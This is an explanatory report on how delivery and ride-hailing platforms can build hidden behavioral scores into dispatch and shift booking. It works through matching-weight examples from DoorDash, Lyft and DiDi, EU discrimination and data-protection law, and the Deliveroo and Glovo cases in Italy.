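# Hidden behavioral scoring in algorithmic task allocation

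## What task allocation does and how a score can be hidden in it

Task allocation means deciding which worker is offered which job, shift or customer. On delivery, ride-hailing and freelance platforms, software makes this decision or prepares it for a client. Dispatch is task allocation in real time, as when an app offers a delivery to one nearby courier. Some platforms also use slot booking, in which workers reserve hours in advance and receive jobs only during those hours. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*.

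Companies often present task allocation as a matter of efficiency. *Using ML and Optimization to Solve DoorDash's Dispatch Problem* (Weinstein, 2021), an article on the American delivery company's engineering blog, describes the goal as offering each order to the courier who can deliver it most efficiently. That description can be true but incomplete, because finding such a courier requires predicting how people will behave, and the obvious data to use is their past behavior. A behavioral score is a number that a platform computes from a worker's past conduct and that affects the worker's later access to work, whether or not the worker can see it. It may draw on customer ratings, missed shifts, signs of risk or the acceptance rate, which is the share of offered jobs that a worker accepts.

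### One order, from tap to offer

A score can put some couriers at a disadvantage before any customer has ordered by limiting their access to shifts. *The Meal Delivery Routing Problem* (Reyes, Erera and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Georgia Tech and the delivery company Grubhub, treats planning shifts and assigning couriers to orders as separate problems. On a platform that works this way, a courier without a shift is never considered when orders are assigned. At Glovo in Italy, riders with a low score had to wait and see which hours were left, according to BusinessLIVE's *‘Digital wild west’ pits low-paid gig workers against one another* (2022). If a platform also normalizes the score, rescaling each worker's result against everyone else's, a courier can fall in the ranking without having done anything differently.

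When a customer placed an order on DoorDash in 2021, according to Weinstein, the dispatch system listed the couriers who were nearby and either free or about to finish a delivery, along with other orders that the same courier might pick up on the way. A courier missing from the list could not be offered the order. The conditions Weinstein mentions are location and availability, but other platforms have vaguer ones. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, notes that on Taskrabbit, a marketplace for household jobs, a worker's appearance in client searches depends on availability, location, pricing and "business factors".

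Machine-learning models then estimated when the food would be ready, how long travel and parking would take, and how likely each courier was to accept. An optimization model used these estimates to score and rank possible offers, balancing efficient use of couriers' time against speed for the customer. A matching weight is the value an algorithm gives to pairing one worker with one job. The model chose offers for the whole market at once, so the nearest courier might not get a particular order. It could also bundle orders, hold one back for a better-placed courier, or give a lower score to a complicated trip whose outcome was hard to predict. Two couriers at the same distance from the restaurant could rank differently because the models' predictions for them differed.

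Work history can also enter the ranking more directly. *LLM-ODDR* (2025), a research proposal for ride-hailing, has a language model choose among available drivers based on their distance, the number of orders they have completed and their reward so far. It instructs the model to balance efficiency with fairness to drivers. A system could use the order counts and rewards to send busy drivers either more work or less, so knowing that it uses work history does not show which workers benefit.

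Lastly, offers can differ in their terms. Feng, Liao and Xie (2026) explain in *Supercharging DoorDash logistics through causal ML and joint optimization* how DoorDash sets peak pay, a bonus for busy periods, together with the share of deliveries that it bundles into one trip. For each area and time slot, the system picks one level of each to minimize delivery time within a total budget. The bonus therefore depends on the place and hour, not on the courier. But the company also ran a small experiment among couriers with bonus variants a dollar higher and a dollar lower, and those differences came from the experiment, not from anyone's conduct.

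The pay offered for the same job can also change for a single worker. The Guardian's *‘It’s a nightmare’: couriers mystified by the algorithms that control their jobs* describes a man whose app repeatedly offered him the same pickup, at £14.74, then £12.30, then £16.08. Two couriers comparing offers would therefore struggle to tell whether a difference in pay reflected individual rates or a temporary change in price.

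Feng and colleagues call "assignment" a misnomer because the courier may decline the order. A declined order goes to someone else, but the platform can also record the refusal and use it the next time it allocates an order.

### Four ways to hide a score

Workers may not know that the score exists. AlgorithmWatch's *Food delivery service Glovo* reports that researchers who took apart Glovo's Italian courier app found a rating that matched none of the company's published scores. There is good evidence that the rating exists, but only a suspicion that it is used to make decisions about couriers.

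On other platforms, workers can see their score but cannot reconstruct it. The freelance marketplace Upwork shows a Job Success Score on each profile. Upwork's *How is my Job Success Score calculated* gives the formula "at a high level" as successful outcomes minus negative ones, divided by all outcomes. By that formula, eighteen good contracts and two bad ones make 80 percent, where many people would expect 90. The company calculates the score over 6, 12 and 24 months and displays the best result. Upwork's *What factors affect my Job Success Score* adds that higher-value projects count for more and that a lack of long-term contracts counts against a freelancer, but the simple formula does not include the weight of either factor. The disclosure is useful but too incomplete for a freelancer to check the result.

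A platform can also disclose a score for one purpose and use it for another. Customer ratings seem intended to help other customers judge whom to trust. Wang points out that they are also a management tool, because the marketplace decides how much old reviews affect a worker's future visibility. A worker may know their exact rating without knowing that it also determines their place in a queue. Article 13 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), reproduced in dataprotection.ro's *Rights of the data subjects*, requires an organization to tell people before it uses their personal data for a new purpose.

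A behavioral score is hardest to spot when nothing is labeled a "score". DoorDash estimates whether a courier will accept an order, and engineers would probably describe this, in good faith, as predicting an event. But if the estimate draws on the courier's earlier refusals and lowers the chance of an offer, it functions as a behavioral score. Weinstein does not say which data the estimate uses, so the DoorDash article establishes that the company made this prediction, but not that it penalized couriers for declining orders.

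Platforms can reasonably argue for some secrecy because people game what they can see. Wang notes that EU rules on ranking accept this argument, requiring platforms to explain their main ranking parameters but letting them withhold details that would make manipulation easy. The risk of gaming is a better reason to hide exact thresholds than to hide a worker's own score or the fact that one exists.

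### What "neutral" can mean

A company that calls its task allocation neutral may mean that the same rule applies to everyone, that its database doesn't record protected traits such as religion or race, or that no manager can favor a friend. A system can meet all three conditions and still give some groups less work.

A hypothetical platform lets couriers book next week's hours in order of a score, which is the share of last month's eight busiest shifts that each courier worked. Those shifts fall on Friday nights and Saturday lunchtimes. One courier works all eight and little else, and scores 100 percent. Another works thirty hours a week from Sunday to Thursday and never misses a booking, but scores zero because they keep the Jewish Sabbath from Friday evening to Saturday evening. The platform uses the same formula for both, does not record religion, and ranks couriers without human involvement.

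Weekend attendance is a proxy here, a measured feature that carries information about a trait nobody recorded. It is a rough one, because it also picks out parents who look after their children at weekends and misses the many religious couriers who work on Saturdays. It can still push a group down the list on average. Leaving religion out of the database does not fix the problem and makes it harder to notice, since the company cannot compare groups it has not identified.

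Under European Union law, a rule that applies equally to every courier can still be discriminatory. *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000) says indirect discrimination occurs when an "apparently neutral" rule or practice would put people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary. Meeting customer demand on Friday nights could be a legitimate aim, but the means would still have to pass that test. Intent is not part of the definition. The directive covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, while other EU laws deal with race and sex. It applies to conditions for access to self-employment, which matters for couriers whom platforms do not treat as employees. It also lets national law accept statistics as proof.

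A newer law, the European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024), forbids platforms from processing personal data to infer traits such as a worker's religion, health, ethnic origin or union membership. The invented platform could plausibly say that it complies, since it only counts shifts and infers nothing. A more relevant provision requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how decisions that their systems make or support affect workers, including their equal treatment.

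### Rights to an explanation

An access request is a person's demand, under Article 15 of the GDPR, for the data an organization holds about them. If the organization makes automated decisions about that person, it must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved. Under Article 22, an automated decision is one that is made solely by automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The GDPR prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

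Article 22 of the GDPR can apply to predictions. The Court of Justice of the EU held in *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) that a credit agency's estimate of future behavior counts as an automated decision when banks give it a determining role in lending. That ruling concerned credit, and a platform could still argue that one missed delivery is too small to be significant, although a few hundred can make up a worker's income. The Court said in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), on a later credit case, that an explanation must let people understand which of their data the system used and how. Telling them how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over an algorithm is not.

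Unlike Article 22, the Platform Work Directive also covers systems that only support a human decision, and it requires platforms to disclose the relative importance of their main parameters. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three that had done so: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Meanwhile, Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports on a proposal before the European Parliament that could let companies resist access requests that workers make to gather evidence for an employment dispute.

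### Testing for drift

Objective drift is a growing gap between a company's stated purpose for an allocation system and what the system rewards in practice. It can happen without bad intent. Engineers cannot optimize "good service" directly, so they pick something they can measure. Feng and colleagues say that DoorDash minimizes delivery time as a stand-in for customers' long-term orders. They also describe a flaw in an earlier stand-in, which set targets for courier supply. Once the targets were met, DoorDash's systems counted no further benefit from improving supply, even though there was one, so the company dropped the targets. This example concerns service to customers and is not evidence of unfairness to couriers, but a measure of "reliability" can go wrong in the same way.

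The test for drift compares four things: the stated aim, the measured inputs, the effect on access to work, and the company's justification. Suppose the invented platform says it rewards reliability. Its input is attendance at eight weekend shifts, which is different from reliability, since the Sabbath-keeper has never missed a booking. The effect is that this courier chooses shifts last for every day of the week. The platform may answer that it needs riders on Friday nights. That aim is legitimate and might well justify giving regular Friday riders first pick of Friday shifts, but it hardly justifies making the Sabbath-keeper choose last for Tuesday.

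No single kind of evidence covers all four. Engineering papers are strongest on aims and inputs, but they cover only the version of the system that the company chose to describe. Weinstein's article, for instance, has no figures on how offers were distributed across groups of couriers. Inspectors can demand internal records and check what outsiders have inferred, but an inspection describes one company at one time. In EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*, the researchers who examined the courier app say the Italian authority's investigation confirmed their technical discovery.

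Courts apply the law to what the parties proved, so much depends on who had the burden of proof. In one case that Turki summarizes, Uber lost against three drivers because it had not shown meaningful human involvement in closing their accounts. We can learn little from such a finding about how the software ranks people.

In Human Rights Watch research cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, drivers in a dozen countries said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings. The interviews cannot establish how the ratings work, but they show that workers' beliefs about them can be enough to put people in danger.

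Statistical studies are the best way to show that a group gets less work, provided the comparison is sound. Wang observes that an empty calendar may reflect falling demand, clients' preferences, a change in the worker's profile or an action by the platform. To tell these causes apart, researchers need records that link changes in ranking or eligibility to dates, job categories and the work available at the time. They also have to decide what to hold constant. If they compared only couriers with equal scores on the invented platform, the results would not show the disadvantage to Sabbath-keepers, because the score causes it.

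Wang cites a 2026 survey by two EU agencies of 3,830 platform workers in 15 countries, which found that 43 percent faced a mix of surveillance, competitive incentives and limited freedom over their work. The agencies used a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to reach, so the percentage can't be generalized to all platform workers. The survey also didn't measure how a change in ranking affects workers' income.

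## How matching algorithms use predictions about the worker

Large platforms usually treat dispatch as an assignment problem. Each possible pairing of a worker with an open job has a weight, and the software chooses the set of pairings with the highest total weight. A worker's past conduct affects the result whenever it affects the weights, for instance through a prediction of what the worker will do next.

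### The assignment problem

Let w_ij be the matching weight of worker i with job j, and let x_ij be 1 if the platform offers job j to worker i and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is then:

```
maximize     Σ w_ij · x_ij     over all workers i and jobs j
subject to   Σ x_ij ≤ 1        over all jobs j, for each worker i
             Σ x_ij ≤ 1        over all workers i, for each job j
```

The constraints allow each worker at most one job and each job at most one worker. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, use this formula to describe dispatch at Lyft, an American ride-hailing company. A standard procedure called the Hungarian method solves the problem exactly, so the company's main decision is how to set the weights. Lyft can also filter out some pairs beforehand to keep the calculation small. According to Azagirre and colleagues, most of Lyft's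 improvements to its matching over the years have been better choices of weights and filters.

DoorDash has a similar model, with a yes-or-no variable for each pairing of courier and order. The company solves it several times a minute, region by region.

A simpler method is to send the nearest worker. *Taxi dispatching strategies with compensations* (2024) describes a rule called first come, first served, in which a dispatcher sends each waiting customer the nearest free taxi and repeats the process whenever a new customer calls or a taxi becomes free. The dispatcher only needs to know where the free taxis are, so a driver who refused ten trips yesterday has the same chance of getting the next one as any other driver in the same place.

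But the nearest-worker rule can waste a lot of time. In an example from Azagirre and colleagues, Rider 1 is two minutes from Driver B and three minutes from Driver A. A moment later Rider 2 asks for a ride, five minutes from B and ten from A. If the platform has already sent B to Rider 1, A must drive ten minutes to Rider 2, and the two pickups take twelve minutes in total. Sending A to Rider 1 and B to Rider 2 would take eight. Lyft therefore collects requests and free drivers for a few seconds and matches them all at once, which is called batched matching.

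The waste is worst when drivers are scarce. The nearest driver may then be far away, and long pickups leave drivers less time to serve other riders, so even fewer are free. Economists call this spiral a wild goose chase. Batching helps, although riders wait a little longer to find out which driver is coming.

Batched matching doesn't require information about anyone's conduct. A platform could get the eight-minute result with weights that depend only on travel time. However, batching replaces a distance, which a worker can check on a map, with a number that the company can calculate from anything it knows.

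### Where conduct enters the weight

Workers can refuse offers, so a platform may prefer a slightly worse pairing that is more likely to go ahead. The simplest way to express this is

```
w_ij = p_ij × v_j
```

where p_ij is the predicted chance that worker i accepts job j, and v_j is the value of the job to the platform. A job worth 10 has a weight of 9 for a worker who will probably take it and 3 for one who probably won't.

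Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II*, use a weight of this kind as the benchmark for conventional dispatch, which offers a job to one driver at a time. Their weight is set for each pair of driver and job, so it is also higher when the driver is nearby. They write that Lyft's match scores depend on predicted pickup time, trip duration, pay and "driver utilization", a term that usually means the share of a driver's time spent on trips. Utilization could also bring work history into the weight, but they don't explain how Lyft calculates it.

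A predicted chance of acceptance can reflect circumstances rather than a judgment about the worker. Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in the companion paper, *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft I*, that a driver farther from the rider is more likely to refuse. Weinstein mentions that DoorDash expects fewer acceptances when it rains in places where many couriers ride motorbikes. A model that used only distance, weather and vehicle type would give the same prediction for any two couriers on motorbikes at the same spot. A model produces a behavioral score only if it also uses each courier's past behavior. One could test for this by changing a worker's record while keeping the location, vehicle and job the same, and checking whether w_ij changes.

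The same goes for predictions of lateness and travel time. According to Weinstein, DoorDash could estimate how long parking will take at a particular store by averaging the times that couriers had needed there over the past month. A slow parker would then get the same estimate as a fast one. If a platform instead averaged each courier's own delivery times, a courier who climbs stairs slowly because of a bad knee could get a lower weight for every order, even though the platform has no record of the knee problem.

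Predicted cancellations and predicted safety risk, as with Uber's safety score, can also lower a matching weight. Some platforms show workers their acceptance rate and reward certain levels, but a prediction used in the matching weight affects matches whether or not the app displays anything.

### Two couriers and two jobs

Suppose that two couriers, A and B, are free and that two jobs of equal value are waiting. A is nearer to job 1 but has turned down many offers recently. The platform predicts these chances of acceptance:

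| | Job 1 | Job 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Courier A | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Courier B | 0.90 | 0.50 |

If the platform pairs A with job 2 and B with job 1, the total is 0.55 + 0.90 = 1.45. The other pairing gives 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10. B therefore gets job 1, even though A is closer.

These totals are the expected number of accepted offers, so the platform has a good reason for its choice. If the couriers decide independently, the chance that both refuse is 4.5 percent under the chosen pairing and 20 percent under the other, a difference customers would notice.

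Losing a nearby job is weak evidence that courier A has a bad score or that the platform is punishing them for refusing work. B gets job 1 because B's chances differ by 0.40 between the two jobs, while A's differ by only 0.05. If A's record were worse and both of A's chances fell by 0.20, the allocation would stay the same. A could also lose job 1 with a better prediction than B's. If A's chances were 0.92 for job 1 and 0.90 for job 2, A would still get job 2, because that allocation would total 1.80 and the reverse would total 1.42.

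The level of the prediction matters much more when there isn't enough work for everyone. If job 2 disappears, the platform offers job 1 to B at 0.90, and A gets nothing.

Now suppose the platform removes each worker's history and predicts acceptance from distance and the type of job. A's predicted chance of accepting job 1 might become 0.80 and B's 0.70, because A is nearer. For job 2, both couriers might have a chance of 0.55. Giving A job 1 and B job 2 now yields a total of 1.35, against 1.25 for the other pairing, so A gets job 1. A would also get job 1 if it were the only job.

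Whether this is a good trade depends on how accurate the personal predictions were. If they were right, the platform expects 1.35 accepted offers but will average 1.10, which is 0.35 fewer than if it had chosen based on history. If A's refusals all came from one week with a broken bicycle, the personal prediction was too low and the platform loses less, or nothing.

A platform could go further and use one average chance of acceptance for everyone. Both pairings would then have the same total in the formula above, and the platform would need something else, such as pickup time, to decide between them.

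### Why platforms predict acceptance

A failed offer takes up both the driver's and the rider's time. Ekbatani and colleagues describe conventional dispatch at Lyft, where a driver may have ten or twenty seconds to respond. During that time the driver can't receive another offer and no other driver can receive the request. After a refusal, the request goes back into the pool for a later round. When refusals are common, riders wait longer and more of them give up.

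Weinstein gives a similar explanation for DoorDash. Because couriers can decline offers but orders still have to arrive on time, the company tries to predict which offers a courier will want. This can help workers as well as customers, since a courier who never accepts supermarket orders probably prefers not to see them.

That argument is strongest for predictions about particular kinds of jobs, because the courier who dislikes supermarket orders loses only jobs they didn't want. It's weaker when a platform lowers a worker's chances for all jobs because they have declined many offers, since they may then miss jobs they would have taken. The same model can make both kinds of prediction, and it's impossible to tell from p_ij alone which kind produced it.

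### Published systems from DiDi, Lyft and DoorDash

DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, included drivers' likelihood of accepting orders in its matching objective early on. Traditional taxi dispatch took orders one at a time and looked for a driver likely to accept each. In *A Taxi Order Dispatch Model based On Combinatorial Optimization*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2017) estimated how likely drivers were to accept and dispatched many orders together. According to *Optimizing Online Matching for Ride-Sourcing Services with Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the aim was to maximize the success rate over all orders. This is close to the two-courier example, where every job is worth the same and the platform counts expected acceptances.

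A year later Xu and colleagues published a successor that combined learning with planning. The system used historical data to learn the long-term value of dispatch decisions offline, then added those values to the objective when it matched drivers and orders in real time. A short trip to a busy district could now be worth more than a longer one to a quiet suburb, because the driver would find the next passenger sooner. *Ride-Hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning* describes the company's wider move from combinatorial optimization to reinforcement learning, in which software makes decisions, observes the results and adjusts its later decisions. The platform matched tens of millions of trip requests a day.

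Lyft's version, which the company introduced everywhere in 2021, learns while it runs. It estimates V(s), how much an average driver in situation s, which includes place, time and type of vehicle, can expect to earn over the next few hours. Azagirre and colleagues give the example of two drivers who start in Oakland at 7 am. One earns $300, while the other takes fewer trips or logs off early and earns $150. The value of being in Oakland at 7 am is the average, $225.

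Lyft then sets the matching weight equal to the advantage of a trip, meaning the extra earnings it brings a driver in the long run:

```
advantage = r + (1 − p) × (γ^d · V(s′) − V(s))
```

Here r is the expected fare, p is the chance of cancellation, d is the length of the trip, V(s′) is the value of being at the destination, and γ is a discount factor that makes later earnings count for less. Suppose the expected fare is $45, the destination is worth $240 and there is no discounting. A trip from Oakland that is certain to go ahead has an advantage of $60, which is the $45 fare plus a $15 gain from moving to the destination. With a 20 percent chance of cancellation, the gain from moving falls to $12. After each match, the system compares the result with its estimate and adjusts V(s) slightly.

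This design shows that a learning system doesn't have to rate individuals. A driver who logs off early has the same V(s) as one who works all day, since both get the average. If Lyft had estimated future earnings separately for each driver, the habit of stopping early would have affected the weight, as perhaps would the reason for it, such as collecting children from school. The probability p may be an exception, since either the rider or the driver can cancel, and Azagirre and colleagues don't explain whether Lyft calculates it from the individual driver's past cancellations.

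Lyft tested the system in an unusually large switchback experiment, turning the new algorithm on and off for everyone in a region at once. An ordinary A/B test, with the new algorithm for half the users and the old one for the rest, would not have worked because both groups share the same streets and drivers. If the new algorithm spread drivers better across a city, the control group would benefit too. Lyft chose the setting for a time slot at random, gave the next slot the opposite setting, and reversed the whole schedule the following week. Analysts discarded the data around each switch. Most measures took two or three hours to settle, so the slots had to be longer than four hours.

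The share of ride requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13 percent. Rider cancellations fell by 3 percent, the share of completed rides with a five-star rating rose by 1 percent, and Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year.

This is strong evidence that the algorithm improved service on average, but the evidence about drivers is weaker. Azagirre and colleagues conclude that drivers gained earning opportunities, which is plausible when more rides go ahead, but none of the four results they list measures driver earnings. They also don't break the gains down by driver, so some drivers could have lost work even if the total rose. A switchback test also can't detect effects that build up over months, such as drivers quitting, because the same drivers experience both settings within days.

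Weinstein describes DoorDash's testing methods, including simulations and switchback experiments, but gives no figures for the effect of predicting acceptance. He says the scoring function is meant to allow for errors in the predictions, including those about acceptance. This matters for couriers with short or erratic records, whose behavior is harder to predict, but he doesn't say how DoorDash handles them.

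In most of these systems, prediction and matching are separate steps, so an inspector could in principle ask for the predicted chance of acceptance and see how it changed the outcome. *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach for Micro-View Order-Dispatching* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes merging the steps at DiDi. A single neural network would handle uncertain behavior and produce the assignments directly. This might improve matching, but it may leave no separate number for an inspector to examine or a company to remove. The inspector would have to examine the network's inputs and test how changing them affects its decisions.

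### Dispatch without a driver's history

The two Lyft papers from 2026 come closest to testing what a platform loses by ignoring a driver's record. They study non-exclusive dispatch, in which the platform sends the same request to several drivers at once. The platform can then give the ride to the first driver who accepts, or wait for all the answers and choose the accepting driver with the highest match score.

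The simulation in Ekbatani and colleagues uses ride requests and driver positions from 25 minutes of a weekday afternoon in an American metropolitan area. Each simulated driver has a base chance of accepting a ride, which is 0.1 for 10% of drivers and 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 for 30% each. The researchers calibrated these shares to Lyft's data. Each ride has a quality multiplier of 0.5, 1 or 1.5, and the chance that a driver accepts it is the base chance times the multiplier, capped at 0.95. The match score depends only on distance, so a driver's behavior enters the simulation only through the base chance.

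Predicting acceptance doesn't always work against choosy drivers. Suppose one driver has a base acceptance chance of 0.9 and another 0.3, two rides are equally close to both, and rides are offered in the conventional way, one at a time. If one ride is ordinary and the other poor, the reliable driver should get the ordinary one, for 0.90 + 0.15 = 1.05 expected acceptances, compared with 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75 if the rides are swapped. If one ride is ordinary and the other attractive, the choosy driver should get the attractive one, for 0.90 + 0.45 = 1.35 compared with 0.95 + 0.30 = 1.25. The reliable driver will probably accept either of these rides, so the better one should go to the driver who might otherwise refuse. If only one ride is available, the reliable driver always gets it.

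The researchers ran 2,000 versions of the market, drawing new driver types and ride qualities each time. Conventional dispatch, with full knowledge of each driver's chance of acceptance, took about 43 seconds to match a rider and completed just under 260 matches. When the platform could notify up to three drivers and the first to accept got the ride, the average time fell to about 39 seconds, and both the number of matches and their average score rose.

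They then removed the individual histories. The platform assumed a base chance of 0.4 for every driver, while the simulated drivers still behaved according to their true chances. Non-exclusive dispatch without individual histories still beat conventional dispatch with them on match time, number of matches and match score. It performed only slightly worse than non-exclusive dispatch with histories. The researchers consider this approach particularly relevant to fairness because dispatch decisions don't depend on "a driver's specific history or behavioral profile".

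The main comparison changes both the number of drivers notified and the use of history, so it doesn't show how much worse conventional dispatch would perform without individual predictions. I would not read this as proof that history is useless. The comparison does show that a platform can get the benefits of prediction in another way. If three drivers receive an offer, it matters less that the platform can't tell which of them will refuse.

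The result also depends on drivers accepting rides as readily as before. Under non-exclusive dispatch, a driver can accept a ride and then lose it to someone else, which is frustrating and may make drivers less willing to accept. In a further test, the advantage remained when acceptance fell by 20 percent but largely disappeared when it fell by 40 percent. The simulation measured averages for the whole market, so it doesn't show whether choosy drivers received more offers once the platform ignored their history.

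Sending an offer to several drivers doesn't remove individual predictions by itself, since the platform still has to decide whom to notify. Ekbatani and colleagues give an example with four drivers, where the first to accept gets the ride:

| Match score | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 4 | 100% |
| 1 | 100% |

The best choice is to notify the drivers with scores of 10 and 4, for an expected score of 5.5. Adding the driver with a score of 5 lowers the expected score to about 5.48, because that driver rarely accepts and might occasionally take the ride from the driver with a score of 10. A low predicted chance of acceptance therefore keeps a better-placed driver from being notified. If the platform assumed the same chance for everyone, it would never notify the driver with a score of 4 but not the one with a score of 5.

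Some rules are less harsh on drivers who are likely to refuse. One, which researchers designed to resemble industry practice, ranks drivers by match score and adds them to the offer list in order until it reaches someone whose chance of refusing is below 80 percent, or until the list is full. A driver with a high match score who refuses almost everything still gets the offer, but has to compete with other drivers for it.

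Ignoring individual histories can also make the matching problem easier to solve. Ekbatani and colleagues show that when the platform waits for all the answers and picks the best, it can quickly find the optimal set of notifications if every driver has the same chance of accepting a given ride. With individual chances the problem is NP-hard, so no fast exact method is known for large cases. However, their approximate method came within 1 percent of the optimum on average in market snapshots based on Lyft data, so easier computation is more a convenience than a decisive reason to ignore individual histories.

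Drivers who often refuse offers would wait longer even if the platform ignored their history, because they stay in the idle pool while drivers who accept readily leave it. In the simulation, the average base chance of accepting an offer was about 0.55 across all drivers but only about 0.4 among those idle at a given moment. To find a hidden penalty, researchers would therefore have to compare the offers drivers receive, not just their waiting times.

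### From a published model to a working system

Engineering papers show what a platform can calculate, but deployed versions may differ. Ekbatani and colleagues state that they don't aim to reproduce Lyft's full production system, and they use a distance-based score in place of the company's own. Azagirre and colleagues leave out features that Lyft's working system needs, such as swapping drivers after a match or matching a driver who hasn't yet dropped off the current passenger. An early version of their algorithm did not account for some of these complications and recommended poor matches in a significant number of cases.

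DoorDash also continuously retrains its models, according to Weinstein, and each week it randomly assigns regions and time periods to different groups of experiments. Two couriers in different cities could therefore face different formulas in the same week, and a description from August 2021 may no longer match either formula.

Patents are less direct evidence of practice, because a company can patent a method without ever using it. IBM's *Adaptive dispatching engine for advanced taxi management* describes matching passengers to taxi drivers using scores for both. It also explicitly uses past conduct, in the form of a "conditional historical acceptance rate", to help assign trips.

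The features used in recent research vary widely. The 2026 Lyft papers use location and a chance of acceptance, while *LLM-ODDR*, from 2025, uses work history directly. Designers can also add fairness constraints to the matching problem. The strongest evidence of how a particular platform uses predictions would be a list of the inputs to its acceptance model and a log of the weights it gave to the workers available at the time of each offer.

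## Scores that decide who books shifts first

In slot booking systems, a behavioral score can affect how work is allocated before dispatch begins, by determining which workers reserve hours first. Two such systems in Italy are unusually well documented because unions sued Deliveroo and the data protection authority inspected Foodinho, which runs Glovo in Italy.

### Deliveroo's reliability and participation scores

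Until November 2020, Deliveroo Italy estimated how many couriers it would need in the coming week and offered work sessions to match. On Sunday afternoon, the app told each courier what time they could start booking on Monday. Couriers with the best scores could book from 11:00, a second group from 15:00 and the rest from 17:00. Three unions described these rules in a December 2019 lawsuit, and the Bologna court set out their account in its order (Tribunale di Bologna, 2020).

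The score had two inputs, reliability and participation. Purificato (2021) quotes the court's definitions of both in *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm*. Reliability depended on how often a courier booked a session but failed to log in within the first 15 minutes. Participation was the number of times the courier was available during the most important hours for home delivery, from 20:00 to 22:00 on Friday, Saturday and Sunday. According to the unions, couriers also had to be inside the booked zone when they logged in, and canceling with less than 24 hours' notice lowered their statistics.

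The statistics covered the last 14 days on which the courier had booked sessions. Purificato takes this to mean working days, and if that is right, the same mistake stayed on the record longer for couriers who worked less. A missed session would count for a little over two weeks if the courier worked six days a week, and for seven weeks if they worked two.

Deliveroo disputed much of the unions' account. It told the court that couriers could cancel up to the start of a session without affecting their statistics. Purificato, who wrote after the court had heard witnesses, includes the 24-hour rule in her description of the system.

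The company also argued that booking was optional. Under the contract, couriers could use "free login", which meant opening the app without a reservation and waiting for offers. If free login brought in plenty of work, a low score did little harm. But Deliveroo offered as many sessions as it expected to need, so couriers without a booking probably had to rely on unexpected demand and on colleagues who didn't turn up. Figures on how many orders they received would show whether free login brought in enough work.

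Deliveroo's third reply was that the unions had blamed the wrong software. Its algorithm, Frank, assigned orders to couriers and, the company said, had no connection with the booking system or the statistics. If so, two couriers waiting at the same corner had the same chance of an order whatever their scores. That would not answer the unions' complaint, which was about booking rather than dispatch.

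On November 2, 2020, less than four weeks before the final hearing, Deliveroo stopped using the statistics to control access to the calendar. It then asked the court to close the case because the system no longer existed. The court refused because the unions also wanted a declaration and damages. At the end of December, it ruled that the booking system had been discriminatory.

### The four parts of Glovo's excellence score

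On October 1, 2022, a courier named Sebastian Galassi died in a road accident in Florence while making a delivery for Foodinho. Two days later, the company sent his account an automatic message saying it had been deactivated because he had broken the terms and conditions. Press reports about the message led Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, to order inspections. These produced the most detailed public description of a booking score, which appears in the Garante's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed the case.

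Foodinho opened its calendar at 16:00 on Mondays and Thursdays, and couriers with a higher "excellence score" could book before the others. As the company explained it to inspectors in early 2023, the score had four components, which covered the last 28 days on which the courier had used the platform:

- **Contribution:** the number of orders the courier delivered.
- **No-show:** the number of times the courier booked a slot but did not check in, which was possible from 25 minutes before the start until 10 minutes after it.
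- **Customer rating:** feedback from customers, who could give a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
- **High-demand slots:** the time the courier worked during the six busiest hours of the week, compared with the total. These were generally three hours at dinner on Saturday and three on Sunday.

Each component ran from 0 to 5, and so did the overall score. Foodinho normalized all of them against the city's whole fleet and gave recent conduct more influence than conduct from four weeks earlier. The weights differed by city. In Florence the formula was:

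```
score = 0.45 × contribution + 0.05 × no-show
      + 0.33 × customer rating + 0.17 × high-demand slots
```

The decision doesn't specify whether a higher no-show score is better or worse. The following example assumes that a higher score is better for every component, so a no-show score of 5 means no missed bookings. The example also leaves out the extra weight given to recent days and the final normalization.

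| | Contribution | No-show | Customer rating | High-demand slots | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier A | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.22 |
| Courier B | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 2.47 |
| Courier C | 4 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 3.97 |

Couriers A and B have equally good records for keeping bookings and equally happy customers. A scores 1.75 points higher than B, with 0.90 from making more deliveries and 0.85 from working at weekend dinnertime. Courier C works as much as A but has the worst no-show record in the city, and still books well before B.

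With these weights, a terrible no-show record could lower a courier's score by at most 0.25 points, while never working at weekend dinnertime could lower it by 0.85. Contribution and high-demand slots together made up 62 percent of the score. The score in Florence therefore mainly rewarded working a lot and at high-demand times, and punctuality hardly mattered. Foodinho internally called the contribution component "seniority", although a busy newcomer could outscore a veteran who worked less.

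The company told inspectors that a courier could cancel a slot up to one minute before it started "without any penalty". This was more generous than the 24-hour rule that the unions described at Deliveroo, but the company's claim was true only of the no-show component of the score. A courier who canceled a Saturday evening slot still lost high-demand hours and the deliveries they would have made.

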